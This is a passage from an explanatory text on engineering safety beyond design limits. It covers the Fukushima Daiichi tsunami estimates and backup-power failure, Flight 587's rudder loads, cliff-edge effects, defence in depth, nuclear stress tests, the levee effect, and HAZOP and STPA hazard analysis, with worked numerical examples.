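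A rising sea reduces a wall's protection just as sinking ground does. On the imaginary coast in the earlier floodwall example, a rise of 5 mm a year would add 25 cm in 50 years, and a wall built for the 100-year flood would then protect only against about the 60-year flood.

Even when the assumption of no trend is wrong, it is hard to replace. An analyst who estimates that trend from 50 years of maxima on the same coast will get a standard error of about 6 mm a year, which is larger than the trend itself, because the readings vary so much from year to year. Projected 50 years ahead, that becomes an error of about 31 cm, more than the 25 cm the analyst would miss by assuming no trend. Natural swings that last for decades can also look like a trend in a short record. Defenders of the old method therefore reasonably argue that a model known to be slightly wrong may predict better than a more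 realistic one with too little data behind it.

Their point is much weaker when the trend comes from other evidence, such as tide gauges in many places or the physics of warming oceans. Analysts can then fit the curve to local readings as before and shift it by the expected rise. Milly and colleagues also want to keep using observations, with models to help interpret them.

Conditions can also change during the event. The 2011 earthquake lowered the ground at Fukushima Daiichi by about 0.66 metres, so the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 had dropped from 10 metres to about 9.3 metres by the time the tsunami arrived.

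The biggest change at Fukushima between 1966 and 2011 was in people's knowledge of the hazard. Japanese regulations did not require operators to reassess the hazard, though several other countries had made periodic safety reviews an established practice in the 1990s.

### A condition outside the analysis

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, met turbulence in another aircraft's wake shortly after leaving New York. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals back and forth several times. The tail fin broke off, and the aircraft crashed in the Belle Harbor neighbourhood. All 260 people on board died, as Warwick reported in FlightGlobal.

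The load on an aircraft's tail fin comes from two forces. A deflected rudder pushes the tail sideways, which turns the nose. The oncoming air then strikes the fin at an angle and pushes it the other way, so the two forces partly cancel. If the pilot now reverses the pedals, both forces push in the same direction.

A simplified model, in which the aircraft swings like a weathervane with no damping, shows how fast the load on the fin can grow. Suppose a fully deflected rudder produces 1 unit of force. The nose overshoots its resting position and keeps turning until the air pushes back with 2 units, for a net load of 1. If the pilot fully reverses the rudder at that moment, the load jumps to 3 units. Another reversal at the end of the next swing raises it to 5. A real aircraft damps its swings, so the loads grow more slowly, but a fin that can withstand any single push may still break under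 a series of them at the same airspeed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the fin broke under about twice its limit load. The rules required it to hold only 1.5 times the limit load, so it was about a third stronger than it had to be. The NTSB described the fin's performance as consistent with its design and certification (findings reproduced in FAA, 2022).

Pilots thought they were protected from an accident like Flight 587's. Every airliner has a design manoeuvring speed, below which a wing should stall before a hard pull-up can overload it. Flight 587 was flying below that speed. Flying's *AA587* describes a widespread belief, which even the FAA shared, that no control movement below that speed could damage an aircraft. People had applied a rule about hard pull-ups to every kind of manoeuvre.

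The NTSB blamed the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" pedal inputs, with the A300-600's rudder system and American's training as contributing factors. Airbus and American argued over responsibility for years, and NTSB records show that two board members voted against a change in the order of the two contributing factors. For design, that order matters less than the gap between what Airbus assumed pilots would do and what American taught them. Engineers who leave a condition out of the design basis rely on someone else to prevent it, so they have to make sure that person knows. American's course had taught pilots something close to the opposite by encouraging them to use the rudder to help control roll.

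Running more calculations doesn't help if they all leave out the same condition. In 2002 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, simulated 145 tsunamis with a standard method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, varying the position, depth and angle of the faults. But the method used a fixed list of places where earthquakes could start, and the list left out the part of the Japan Trench opposite the plant.

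### How one flood disabled the backup power

When the magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and needs cooling. The earthquake had cut the power lines to the station, so its emergency diesel generators started, as designed.

The seawalls stopped the first 4-to-5-metre tsunami wave. About ten minutes later, a second wave of 14 to 15 metres swept over them.

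The station had 13 emergency generators, ten of which needed seawater for cooling. The wave wrecked the seawater pumps, which stood in the open on the shore. The other three generators were air-cooled and did not need the pumps. Two of these stayed dry, but their switchgear was in a basement that flooded. Only one generator, at Unit 6, kept working. The water also disabled the batteries or their connections at Units 1, 2 and 4, which left operators there without instruments. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

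If each generator had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of losing at least 12 of the 13 would be about 3 in a million billion. A trial study that TEPCO presented in 2006 gave a yearly chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million for a tsunami above 10 metres at the site. TEPCO says the purpose was to test a new method, and it did not treat the result as the real frequency. But even the lower figure is more than 300 million times the chance of losing at least 12 generators independently. An analyst who took the study at face value would have concluded that almost all the risk of losing the generators came from flooding, and that a fourteenth generator in the same basement would not reduce that risk.

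The shaking also exceeded the design basis, but the IAEA found no sign that it had damaged the main safety features. At Unit 3 it reached about 0.5 g in one direction, where g is the acceleration of gravity, compared with an original design value of about 0.28 g. Japanese rules also required designers to allow for a steady sideways force of about 0.47 g, which gave the buildings more margin than the earthquake estimate alone would have provided. Flooding has a cliff edge, because a building that stands slightly too low fills with water, whereas one that shakes harder than expected loses some of its margin. A station therefore needs either a generous margin against flooding or equipment that works when wet.

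### The 2008 calculation

TEPCO estimated the height of the worst tsunami several times before 2011. The figures in this table come from the IAEA's study and use the same local reference level.

| Year | Tsunami height | Basis | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | water level at a nearby port in 1960 | used it as the official design height |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | the civil engineers' standard method | raised seawater pumps |
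| 2008 | up to 15.7 m | trial with a great earthquake in the trench opposite | asked for further study |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | standard method with newer seabed and tide data | raised pump motors |
| 2011 | 13.1 m, flooding to 15.5 m | the actual tsunami | |

(Published heights for 2011 differ partly because some describe the wave at the coast and others the level that water reached on land.)

The trial followed a proposal by the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a Japanese government body, that a great earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. Because the proposal did not specify how the sea floor would move, TEPCO used a model of an 1896 earthquake further north. The 15.7 metres applied to the southern part of the site. At the seawater pumps for Units 1 to 4, the result was 9.3 metres, still far above the ground level there of 4 metres. Another trial, based on the tsunami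 of 869, gave about 9 metres and no flooding of the main buildings.

In 2009 the electricity companies asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review its list of earthquake sources, and in August 2010 TEPCO set up a working group on protective measures. Both were still at work in March 2011. TEPCO had taken no interim precautions against the higher figure, and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had not demanded any. The agency did not expect to receive a tsunami assessment until 2016. The newer estimates were voluntary, so the design height in the station's licence remained 3.1 metres.

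TEPCO had reasons for waiting. No record showed an earthquake of magnitude 8 off Fukushima, the whole industry used the standard method, and another government council had declined to adopt the Headquarters' proposal. But an investigation commission set up by Japan's parliament said the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". It accused the government, the regulators and TEPCO of collusion (Banks, *The Fukushima accident*), and TEPCO of "delaying tactics" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2014). It traced the root causes to the organisations and the regulatory system, not to the competence of any individual (summary in beSpacific, *Report*).

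Delay is tempting even without collusion, because it usually does no harm. If a disastrous flood has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a manager who spends three years on a better study has a 99.7% chance of avoiding one in that time. Another three years will look just as safe. But if managers at 100 plants all reason this way for 30 years, they should expect about three disasters among them.

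### Onagawa and Tokai

The Onagawa nuclear station, about 120 km north of Fukushima Daiichi, was closer to the epicentre. The tsunami there reached 13.8 metres, but the station's main ground level was 14.8 metres and its reactors shut down safely. Its owner, the Tohoku Electric Power Company, chose that height when its design estimate for a tsunami was only 2 to 3 metres. Eco-Business' *Japanese nuclear plant survived tsunami, offers clues* credits a past executive who insisted on building much higher than others thought necessary. Tohoku Electric raised its estimate to 9.1 metres in 1987 and 13.6 metres after 2002, both still below the station's ground level.

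The site was originally 30 to 35 metres above sea level, and TEPCO dug it down to 10 metres for Units 1 to 4. Lower ground made it cheaper to pump seawater for cooling, and engineers wanted to put the foundations on firm rock. At the time, 10 metres seemed generous because it was more than three times the height of the design tsunami.

The comparison makes Onagawa look a little better than it should. Large tsunamis had struck its stretch of coast before, and its V-shaped inlets amplify waves, so its owner had more obvious reasons to worry. The basement of one reactor building flooded, though the plant kept its cooling, according to the Taipei Times (2012). One of its five outside power lines survived, according to NucNet's *Accident management measures succeeded at three Japan plants says report*, whereas Fukushima Daiichi lost all of its lines. A metre of spare height is also a small margin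 on a coast where an earthquake can lower the land.

Tokai Daini, further south, is a better example of a company acting on a new estimate. Its 2002 tsunami estimate was 4.9 metres. In 2007 the local government published a new scenario that raised the estimate to 5.7 metres, and the owner built up the wall around the plant's seawater pumps. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 metres there, above the old estimate but below the new one. All three outside power lines failed, but two of the three emergency generators kept running.

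### Does hindsight make the warnings look too clear?

People who know how something ended tend to overrate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Accident investigators are especially prone to it because they start from the disaster and work backwards. Suppose 100 coastal plants each have one alarming study on file and a flood strikes one of them. Investigators will find the study that predicted the flood at that plant, but no one will check the 99 plants that had similar studies and did not flood.

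TEPCO's managers in 2008 had several estimates, most of them between 5 and 10 metres. Japanese scientists did not think that a magnitude 9 earthquake was credible in the trench. The trial estimate of 15.7 metres came close to the real flood partly by luck. It assumed a magnitude of 8.3, and the real earthquake released about 11 times as much energy. The earthquake was so large that it sent out several sets of waves. Some reached Fukushima Daiichi almost together and reinforced one another, a possibility nobody had considered beforehand. At a sister station only 10 km away, the waves did not coincide and the tsunami was 4 metres lower.

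It would therefore be unfair to blame TEPCO for failing to predict the 2011 tsunami, but its managers had enough evidence at the time to see that they should protect the generators, and they were wrong to leave the switchgear in an unprotected basement during years of further study. Suppose a sceptic in 2008 gave the Headquarters' proposal a one in ten chance of being right and thought that, if it was, such earthquakes would happen once in 1,000 years. The yearly chance of a flood would then be about 1 in 10,000, the cut-off British inspectors use for natural hazards in a design basis. Flooding had also disabled equipment at other nuclear stations, including Le Blayais in France in 1999 and Madras in India in 2004.

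The IAEA makes the stronger claim that independent foreign experts would have recommended better methods if Japan had invited them to review the site. This is plausible because some of those methods were already common abroad, but the IAEA made the claim after the accident, and no one can test it.

### Protection that is never needed

Organisations that acted on every alarming study would spend a great deal preparing for disasters that never came. A company that spends money on a higher seawall can't spend it on fire protection or training. The same bias also tends to make people who see a wall stay dry for 40 years conclude that it was a waste.

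A rough calculation can show which protections are worth buying before anyone knows whether they will be needed. Suppose, in an invented example, that a flood has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, the plant will run for another 40 years, and an accident would cost $200 billion. The chance of a flood in that time is 0.4%, so the expected loss is about $800 million. Ignoring interest, and assuming that the protection works, the owner should be willing to spend up to that amount. Watertight doors and higher switchgear for $50 million are clearly worth buying, but a $2 billion seawall costs too much. If the yearly chance is really 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is nearly $8 billion and the wall is worth building as well.

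The owner needs a better estimate of the hazard before deciding on the wall, but the doors are worth buying now under either estimate. At the lower estimate, about 249 of every 250 owners who install the doors will never need them.

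## What happens beyond the limit, and can failure be made gradual?

A seawall raises the flood level a power station can withstand, while watertight doors limit the harm if water comes over the wall. Stations need both, because no design basis covers every possible load. Engineers can often influence what a system does past its limit, and this sometimes costs less than raising the limit.

### Cliff edges

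The IAEA glossary defines a cliff edge effect as very abnormal behaviour caused by "an abrupt transition from one status of a facility to another" after a small change in some condition. Yllera (2015), in *Considerations for the Practical Application of the Safety Requirements*, also quotes a looser definition from the western European regulators' association, which covers any small change with disproportionate consequences. Yllera adds that designers do not always have to locate the edge, since it can be enough to show that the plant stays well away from it.

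*«Cliff Edge Effects» in Safety Justification and Operation of NPP Units* discusses an example from inside a nuclear reactor, where boiling water carries heat away from the fuel rods in small bubbles. If the rods give off too much heat, the bubbles merge into a film of steam, which conducts heat badly, so a slight rise in power can make the metal hundreds of degrees hotter.

Buildings have cliff edges too. In 1968 a gas explosion on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of flats in London, blew out an exterior wall panel. As Liu describes, the structure above lost its support and fell, and the debris brought down floors nearly to ground level. Designers can guard against this by providing alternate load paths, so that neighbouring parts carry the weight if one part fails. These paths require extra material, and a second source of damage can make them fail. In the World Trade Center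 in 2001, the outer frame carried the load around the columns that the aircraft had cut, until fire weakened the remaining structure.

Materials differ in the same way. A glass rod is brittle and snaps with almost no warning, while a paper clip is ductile and bends a long way before it breaks. For a ductile part, permanent bending and breaking are widely separated limit states, so people may have time to act after it bends and before it breaks.

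### The shape of the fragility curve

Suppose two floodwalls each have a 1% chance of failing at their design load. The first has a steep fragility curve (β = 0.10) and the second a flatter one (β = 0.25).

| Load | Chance that the first wall fails | Chance that the second wall fails |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 1% | 1% |
| 1.25 times the design load | 46% | 8% |
| 1.5 times | 96% | 24% |
| 2 times | nearly 100% | 67% |

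Suppose the design load has a return period of 100 years, and each further 50% increase in load is ten times rarer. Multiplying each curve by the probability of the loads gives a yearly chance of failure of about 1 in 320 for the first wall and 1 in 1,000 for the second. Engineers would have to raise the first wall's design load by 22% to make it as safe as the second without changing the shape of its curve. A regulator who compared only the design loads would rate the two walls equal.

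Both factories' ladders had the same median capacity, so a wider spread made the careless factory's ladders worse. These walls instead have the same probability of failure at the design load, so the wall with the wider spread has a much higher median capacity.

The fragility curve also leaves out how bad a failure is. Suppose a kilometre of levee protects a low-lying district of 10 square kilometres, and water stands 10 cm above the crest for three hours. By the standard formula for flow over a broad crest, about 580,000 cubic metres comes over. If the levee holds, the district gets about 6 cm of water. If a gap 100 metres wide and 3 metres deep opens at the start, the district gets about a metre, and water keeps coming in after the peak has passed. The district floods in both cases, but only the levee that breaches has a cliff edge at its crest, where a small rise in water level causes a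 much worse flood.

### Choosing which parts yield first

Earthquake engineers design many buildings to suffer damage in a controlled way. Making an ordinary office block strong enough to survive the worst earthquake undamaged would be very expensive, so they let some parts yield and choose which ones. New Zealand engineers, notably Robert Park and Tom Paulay, developed this method, called capacity design, from the late 1960s.

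Yielding helps because a bending part absorbs energy. Suppose the force on each of two parts rises steadily to F as the part moves a distance u. The brittle part breaks at that point, having absorbed ½Fu. The ductile part yields and keeps resisting with the same force until it has moved 4u, so it absorbs ½Fu + 3Fu, seven times as much, though it is no stronger.

In a building, the beams have to yield before the columns. If a ten-storey building sways 50 cm at the top and the beams yield on every floor, each storey leans by about 5 cm. If the columns of one storey yield first, that storey takes nearly all of the 50 cm and probably collapses. The European earthquake code, Eurocode 8, therefore generally requires the columns at a joint to be at least 30% stronger than the beams that meet there.

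This makes excess strength dangerous in some parts of a structure. Suppose the beams have a design strength of 100 units and the columns 130. If a supplier delivers beam steel that is 40% stronger than ordered, the beams can resist 140 units and the columns yield first. Codes for earthquake zones therefore limit how far the steel may exceed its specified strength.

The method's main drawback is that a building may perform as intended and still be a write-off. In the severe earthquakes that struck Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2010 and 2011, most modern buildings stood long enough for people to get out, but owners and authorities later demolished about 60% of the city centre's concrete buildings of three or more storeys. Some of these could have been repaired, and insurance terms affected many of the decisions to demolish. By contrast, the Canterbury Television building, which had brittle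 columns, collapsed within seconds in February 2011 and killed 115 people.

Long shaking can use up a building's ductility, since each cycle further damages the yielding parts. Ductility also helps much less against a steady load. An earthquake delivers limited energy and then stops, but water keeps pressing on a wall that has started to lean. The wall's ductility gives warning, but it prevents collapse only if someone can reduce the load in time.

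### Spillways and fuse plugs

Dam engineers reduce the load by letting water out. A spillway carries surplus water past the dam so that it does not flow over an earthen crest and wash the dam away. A fuse plug is a section of embankment, lower than the main dam, designed to wash out when water reaches a set level. It usually sits on a concrete sill that stops the erosion from going deeper. The plug needs no electricity, and no operator has to decide to open it.

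A single large fuse plug would still create a cliff edge, because it would send a sudden flood downstream. Engineers can divide the plug into sections with slightly different crest heights, so that a moderate flood opens only one. The dam's owner still loses stored water and has to rebuild the plug, and people downstream get a flood that the dam would otherwise have held back, at least for a while.

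Choosing where a system fails means choosing who bears the damage. The Birds Point–New Madrid Floodway in Missouri is farmland that the US Army Corps of Engineers can flood to lower the Mississippi. On 2 May 2011, after Missouri had gone to court to prevent it and lost, the Corps blew open the levee and flooded about 130,000 acres, which eased the pressure on Cairo, Illinois, and other places.

A safeguard that sits unused for decades can have a much lower capacity than it was designed to have. Debris can block a spillway, its gates can jam, and the ground below it can erode. At Oroville Dam in California in February 2017, the main spillway broke up during use. Operators reduced the flow through it, and the lake rose until water ran over the emergency spillway for the first time since the dam opened in 1968. The flow was a small fraction of what the emergency spillway was meant to carry,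 but the bare hillside below eroded back towards its concrete crest so quickly that officials ordered about 188,000 people to leave.

### Shutting down automatically

If a machine can stop safely, stopping it soon enough is a simple way to limit harm. The designer has to balance missed dangers against false alarms, which reduce output and lead people to ignore the system. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real dangers and falsely signals danger 1% of the time, independently of the others.

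| Rule for shutting down | Real dangers missed | Time spent in false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | 2% |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Engineers call a requirement for more than one signal "coincidence". A two-out-of-three rule, which acts only when at least two of three sensors signal a problem, is much less likely than a single sensor to raise a false alarm or miss a real emergency. It requires two more sensors and the wiring to compare them. A shared fault, such as the same wrong calibration applied to all three sensors, removes most of the benefit.

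Shutdown also fails to protect a system that still needs support once it has stopped. An hour after a reactor shuts down, its fuel still produces a little over 1% of the heat it produces at full power. In a reactor with 3,000 megawatts of thermal power, that is more than 30 megawatts. This is why losing the cooling pumps at Fukushima Daiichi was disastrous even though the reactors had shut down correctly.

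A valve's preset "safe" position can be wrong for the accident that happens. *Peer review report* (2012), by the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group, describes feedwater valves that close when they lose power. Closing them helps seal the containment but also blocks a route for sending cooling water to the steam generators. The group advised plants to work out which position each valve should take when it loses power, and to check that staff could reach the valve to operate it by hand when electrically operated turnstiles had no power.

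### Defence in depth

Because any one of these measures can fail, engineers use several in succession, an approach called defence in depth. Yllera lays out the nuclear version in five levels:

1. Careful design and operation prevent faults.
2. Control and monitoring systems catch abnormal operation.
3. Safety systems control the accidents in the design basis.
4. Further equipment and procedures deal with more severe accidents, including a melted core.
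5. Emergency services protect people if radioactive material escapes.

If three independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If there is also a 2% chance that a common cause, such as a flood, disables all three at once, the chance of losing all of them rises to about 2.1% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001), which is about 21 times as high.

| Arrangement | Chance that every safeguard fails |
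|---|---|
| Three safeguards, no common cause | 0.1% |
| Three safeguards, 2% common cause | 2.1% |
| Four safeguards, 2% common cause | 2.01% |
| Three safeguards, 1% common cause | 1.1% |
| Two safeguards, no common cause | 1% |

Adding a fourth safeguard hardly reduces the risk, while halving the chance of a common-cause failure nearly halves it. Two safeguards with no shared weakness are better than four in the same basement, where one flood could disable them all.

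The levels cannot be completely independent in a real plant. Yllera points out that they share a control room, a containment, operators and exposure to the same hazards, so designers can only aim for as much independence as is practical. The priority is to separate the equipment that deals with a melted core from the equipment meant to prevent the melting. Yllera also warns against accepting a weak level because there are others to back it up. Some failures skip levels, and if a reactor's pressure vessel broke apart, the accident would go straight from the first level to the fifth.

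### Europe's stress tests

After the Fukushima accident, European governments asked how their own reactors would behave beyond the design basis. In 2011 and 2012, fifteen EU countries, Switzerland and Ukraine took part in "stress tests", which were analyses rather than physical tests. Operators assessed their own plants, national regulators reviewed the results, and more than 70 reviewers from 24 countries then examined the national reports and asked over 2,000 questions.

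The tests were supposed to measure how far an earthquake or flood could exceed the design basis before reaching a cliff edge. For the loss of electricity or cooling water, analysts assumed the loss had happened, however unlikely it was, and calculated how long staff would have before the fuel overheated. This was sensible because it avoided any argument about which disaster might cut the power.

| With all AC power lost and no countermeasures | Time until the fuel overheats or is uncovered |
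|---|---|
| Some boiling water reactors | 30 to 40 minutes |
| Large pressurised water reactors | 1 to 4 hours |
| Small pressurised water reactors | about 10 hours |
| British-type advanced gas-cooled reactors | more than 10 hours |
| Storage pool holding a full core of recently used fuel | 7 to 9 hours |

ENSREG notes that the assumptions were often pessimistic and that plants had countermeasures. Pumps driven by their own diesel engines could extend the time to more than 72 hours at some plants. Batteries were typically designed to last 1 to 3 hours, but some lasted 6 to 9 when operators tested them.

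The work on natural hazards was weaker. ENSREG had told countries to assume higher and higher floods and find the level at which something important failed, but only a few did. Many argued that a flood beyond the design basis was too unlikely to consider. For earthquakes, nearly half the countries used neither established method for measuring margins and made only general claims that margins existed. These answers most needed checking, because TEPCO had also believed that its station stood high enough.

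The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) reports that national regulators found no technical reason to close any plant, but nearly all needed improvements. At four reactors, operators would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling. Some measures that countries had agreed after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were still not in place. The Commission estimated that improvements would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor, and roughly €10 billion to €25 billion in total for the EU's 132 reactors. The improvements included bunkered "hardened cores", small sets of safety equipment that can survive much worse conditions than the rest of the plant.

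Opponents of nuclear power thought the exercise too lenient. Greenpeace's *Nuclear Stress Tests* (2012) objected that not all the regulators were independent, and WISE International (2012) reported a Greenpeace-commissioned study that criticised the lack of pass or fail criteria. The second objection is only partly fair. A test meant to find the breaking point doesn't need a pass mark, and having one might have encouraged operators to stop as soon as they reached it. But without one, a country that skipped the flood analysis faced no automatic consequence.

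### Portable equipment and the American rule

In March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to prepare for severe events beyond the design basis, and they bought portable generators, pumps and hoses, which the industry calls FLEX equipment. The industry also keeps shared sets in Memphis and Phoenix that it can send to any plant within about a day.

NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) made the orders a general regulation. The text in force in July 2026, given in eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, requires each plant to plan for losing all AC power and its normal access to cooling at the same time. Staff must be able to keep the cores and storage pools cool and the containments working at every reactor on the site for as long as necessary, with outside help if needed.

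The rule requires plants to protect the portable equipment only against natural hazards up to the severity assumed in the original design basis. A flood just above that level could therefore disable both the plant and the equipment meant to rescue it, which is another case of the common-cause problem.

The commissioners approved the rule 3 to 2, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. Commissioner Jeff Baran told a senator in a letter released by the NRC (2019) that the majority had reversed the agency's earlier position. The draft rule had required plants to protect the equipment against newly calculated floods and earthquakes and to practise using it in drills, but the final version dropped both. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which criticized the decision, says in *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* that the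 new calculations showed flood hazards beyond the original design at about two thirds of American plants.

The majority preferred to deal with the new hazards case by case. In an NRC instruction from January 2019, it told staff to use existing procedures to decide whether each plant's licence needed changing. That could direct money to the sites with real problems, since a plant can survive a flood above its design level if its actual margin is large enough. Baran replied that such changes were never meant to replace the general rule. He seems right about the equipment, because storing a pump on higher ground is cheap compared with rebuilding a seawall.

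Portable equipment is still valuable. A spare generator can supply power whether a storm, a fire or a distant grid failure caused the outage, so it covers causes that nobody listed in advance. The same flood is also unlikely to hit both the plant and the sets in Memphis and Phoenix. But a large pressurised water reactor may have only one to four hours without countermeasures, so something already on the site has to work until the trucks arrive. For new plants, Yllera says designers should not rely on portable equipment for any accident they included in the design, even a severe one.

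### Woods's graceful extensibility

The response depends on people as well as equipment, because people can change what they do. At Fukushima Daini, the sister station to the south, the tsunami damaged most of the cooling system but left one outside power line working. With no procedure for doing so, some 200 workers laid about 9 kilometres of heavy cable, largely by hand, and restored cooling in time.

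David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how people handle emergencies, calls this ability graceful extensibility, an idea he set out in *The Theory of Graceful Extensibility* (2018). Every team or system has finite resources, and its surroundings keep changing, so events will eventually push it towards the limit of what it can handle. Woods calls running out of capacity to respond "saturation". A brittle system collapses as it nears saturation, while an extensible one finds more capacity, often by borrowing from its neighbours.

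A queue shows why people have to act before they reach the limit. Suppose a clinic has one doctor, who can see an average of five patients an hour, and patients arrive at random. With 2.5 arrivals an hour, the average patient spends 24 minutes at the clinic. With 4.5 an hour, that rises to 2 hours, and with 4.9 to 10 hours. A colleague who needs an hour to get there will arrive too late if called only when the waiting room is full. Woods therefore emphasises noticing how much capacity is left, and whether neighbouring units will give up some of their own when asked.

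Spare capacity costs money every day, and borrowing it from other units doesn't work well when a crisis hits them all at once. For example, hospitals can send nurses to each other after a train crash, but much less easily in a pandemic.

The main criticism of the theory is that graceful extensibility is hard to measure. An engineer can load a wing until it breaks, but a manager can't test an organisation the same way, because any surprise the manager stages is one that someone has already imagined. Labelling organisations extensible or brittle after a real crisis, according to whether they coped, doesn't explain the outcome. Woods presents some of his claims as theorems, but they are general statements about adaptive systems and include no quantities that an observer could use to prove them wrong.

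Some parts are measurable. Woods and John Wreathall had earlier proposed plotting an organisation's performance against the demand on it, as engineers plot the stretch of a metal bar against the force applied. A hospital could record how many patients it had when it first called in extra staff, how long the staff took to arrive and how waiting times changed. Those figures would be good evidence of how it responds to familiar surges and weaker evidence of how it would handle a new kind of event, though a hospital that calls for help too late on an ordinary busy night is unlikely to do better in a catastrophe.

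### Do levees draw people into danger?

Protection can also change what is at risk. The geographer Gilbert White argued in the 1940s that flood defences encourage people to build on flood plains, so a flood that gets through causes more damage. Researchers call this the levee effect.

Building behind a levee can cancel the levee's benefit if there is enough of it. Suppose a levee reduces the yearly chance of a flood from 10% to 1%, and a flood would at first destroy $10 million of property. The expected yearly loss falls from $1 million to $100,000. If the property behind the levee then grows fivefold, the expected loss rises to $500,000, which is half the original figure, but a single flood now destroys $50 million. The expected loss would exceed $1 million only if the property grew more than tenfold, but any growth increases the worst loss.

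New Orleans fits White's argument well, because more building was part of the economic case for its levees. Raymond Burby reports in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (2006) that 79% of the benefits the Corps expected from the city's hurricane protection came from new development that the levees would make possible.

Ferdous and colleagues (2020) compared areas along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where a levee protects only one bank. The better protected areas had a higher population density and, in the 2017 flood, a higher death rate, perhaps because people there were less used to floods. This evidence is limited to one flood in one valley, and the areas may differ in other ways.

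It is hard to show that levees cause urban growth on flood plains, since governments tend to build them where towns are already expanding. *Reversal of the Levee Effect towards Sustainable Floodplain Management* (Ding et al., 2023) partly addresses this problem by comparing American flood plains with the counties around them. After levees were built, urban growth sped up more on the flood plains than in the counties as a whole. But this pattern weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s, as flood policy became stricter, which suggests that the levee effect is real but depends on policy. Some of this growth can still be worthwhile, because the benefits of using flat land near a river can exceed the cost of occasional floods.

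American insurance rules still have the opposite effect. Most mortgage lenders must require flood insurance for buildings in the official 100-year flood zone. Once the government accredits a levee as meeting the 100-year standard, it generally removes the land behind the levee from that zone, and the requirement ends. Yet if a levee only just meets that standard, there is still a considerable chance of a larger flood within the life of a mortgage.

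## How can analysts find the conditions under which a system becomes unsafe?

Engineers who want to install a fuse plug, a spare pump or watertight doors first need to know how the system is likely to fail. To find out, they can list the conditions that matter, find the boundary between the combinations the system withstands and those that make it fail, and estimate how likely the system is to cross that boundary. Any condition they leave off the list will also be missing from the boundary and the probability estimate.

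A hypothetical drainage station illustrates the steps. A low-lying village drains into a lake through a canal. When a sensor shows that the lake is high, a controller closes a gate at the canal's mouth and starts a pump, which lifts rainwater over the gate.

### Listing the conditions

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed a structured search called a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team works through the design drawings one part at a time. For each part, the team combines properties, such as flow or level, with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", to identify possible deviations like "no flow". It then asks what could cause each deviation, what would follow and what protection exists.

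| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | no flow through the pump | power cut | rain fills the canal |
| More | more water entering the canal | newly paved land | the pump cannot keep up |
| Reverse | lake water flows back through the pump | idle pump with no non-return valve | the lake floods the village |
| Late | the gate closes late | mud on the sensor | lake water gets in first |

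The guide words prompt the team to consider possibilities that might seem too odd to mention, such as water flowing backwards through idle pumps, which happened in Jefferson Parish during Katrina.

HAZOP's main weakness is that teams usually consider one deviation at a time. A storm can bring heavy rain and cut power to the pump, though either alone would do no harm. Checking combinations soon becomes unmanageable, because 20 deviations make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. The method also starts from drawings of pipes and equipment, so it is less good at finding problems in software or people's decisions.

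Nancy Leveson's method, system-theoretic process analysis or STPA, starts from control. The analyst names the losses to prevent, draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and asks how each command could be dangerous. For the command to close the gate, there are four possibilities:

- The controller does not close the gate although the lake is high.
- It closes the gate during rain while the pump is out of service.
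- It closes the gate too late.
- It stops the gate's motor before the gate is fully shut.

The analyst then looks for ways each of these could happen. For example, closing the gate without a working pump would trap rainwater in the village. This could happen because the programmer never made the controller check the pump, or because a mechanic took the pump away for repair and told nobody. A HAZOP team could easily miss this hazard, because the gate, sensor and controller would all have worked as specified.

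STPA is less useful for judging whether a structure is strong enough. In New Orleans, it would have been better suited to finding the railway floodgate that stood open than the soft clay under the 17th Street wall. It gives no probabilities, so the analyst may end up with a long, unranked list. It also depends on a complete diagram. If a farmer upstream can open a sluice into the same canal but the diagram omits the farmer, the analysis will not cover that sluice.

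Any list of unsafe conditions goes out of date. British nuclear licences require operators to review their safety cases periodically because, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, plants degrade, owners modify them, and people may use them in ways the original designers did not foresee.

### Finding the boundary

After listing the ways the system can fail, the analyst writes a limit-state function for each one. This is the function g from the ladder example, capacity minus load, and the boundary is where g equals zero.

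If only one condition varies, analysts can find the boundary with a few simulations. Suppose the station keeps the village dry when the lake is at 0 metres but not when it is at 4 metres. The analyst simulates 2 metres, then 1 or 3 depending on the result, and keeps halving the gap. Seven runs locate the limit to within about 3 cm, provided that the outcome changes from dry to flooded only once as the lake rises. With six conditions, trying ten values of each in every combination takes a million runs, or nearly two years at a minute per run.

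### The most likely way to fail

The first-order reliability method avoids most of those runs by searching for only the most probable point on the boundary. Suppose that in the worst storm of the year, water enters the canal at an average of 5 cubic metres a second, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The pump can lift an average of 10 cubic metres a second, but wear and debris make its capacity vary, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The inflow and the capacity are independent, each follows a bell curve, and g is the capacity minus the inflow.

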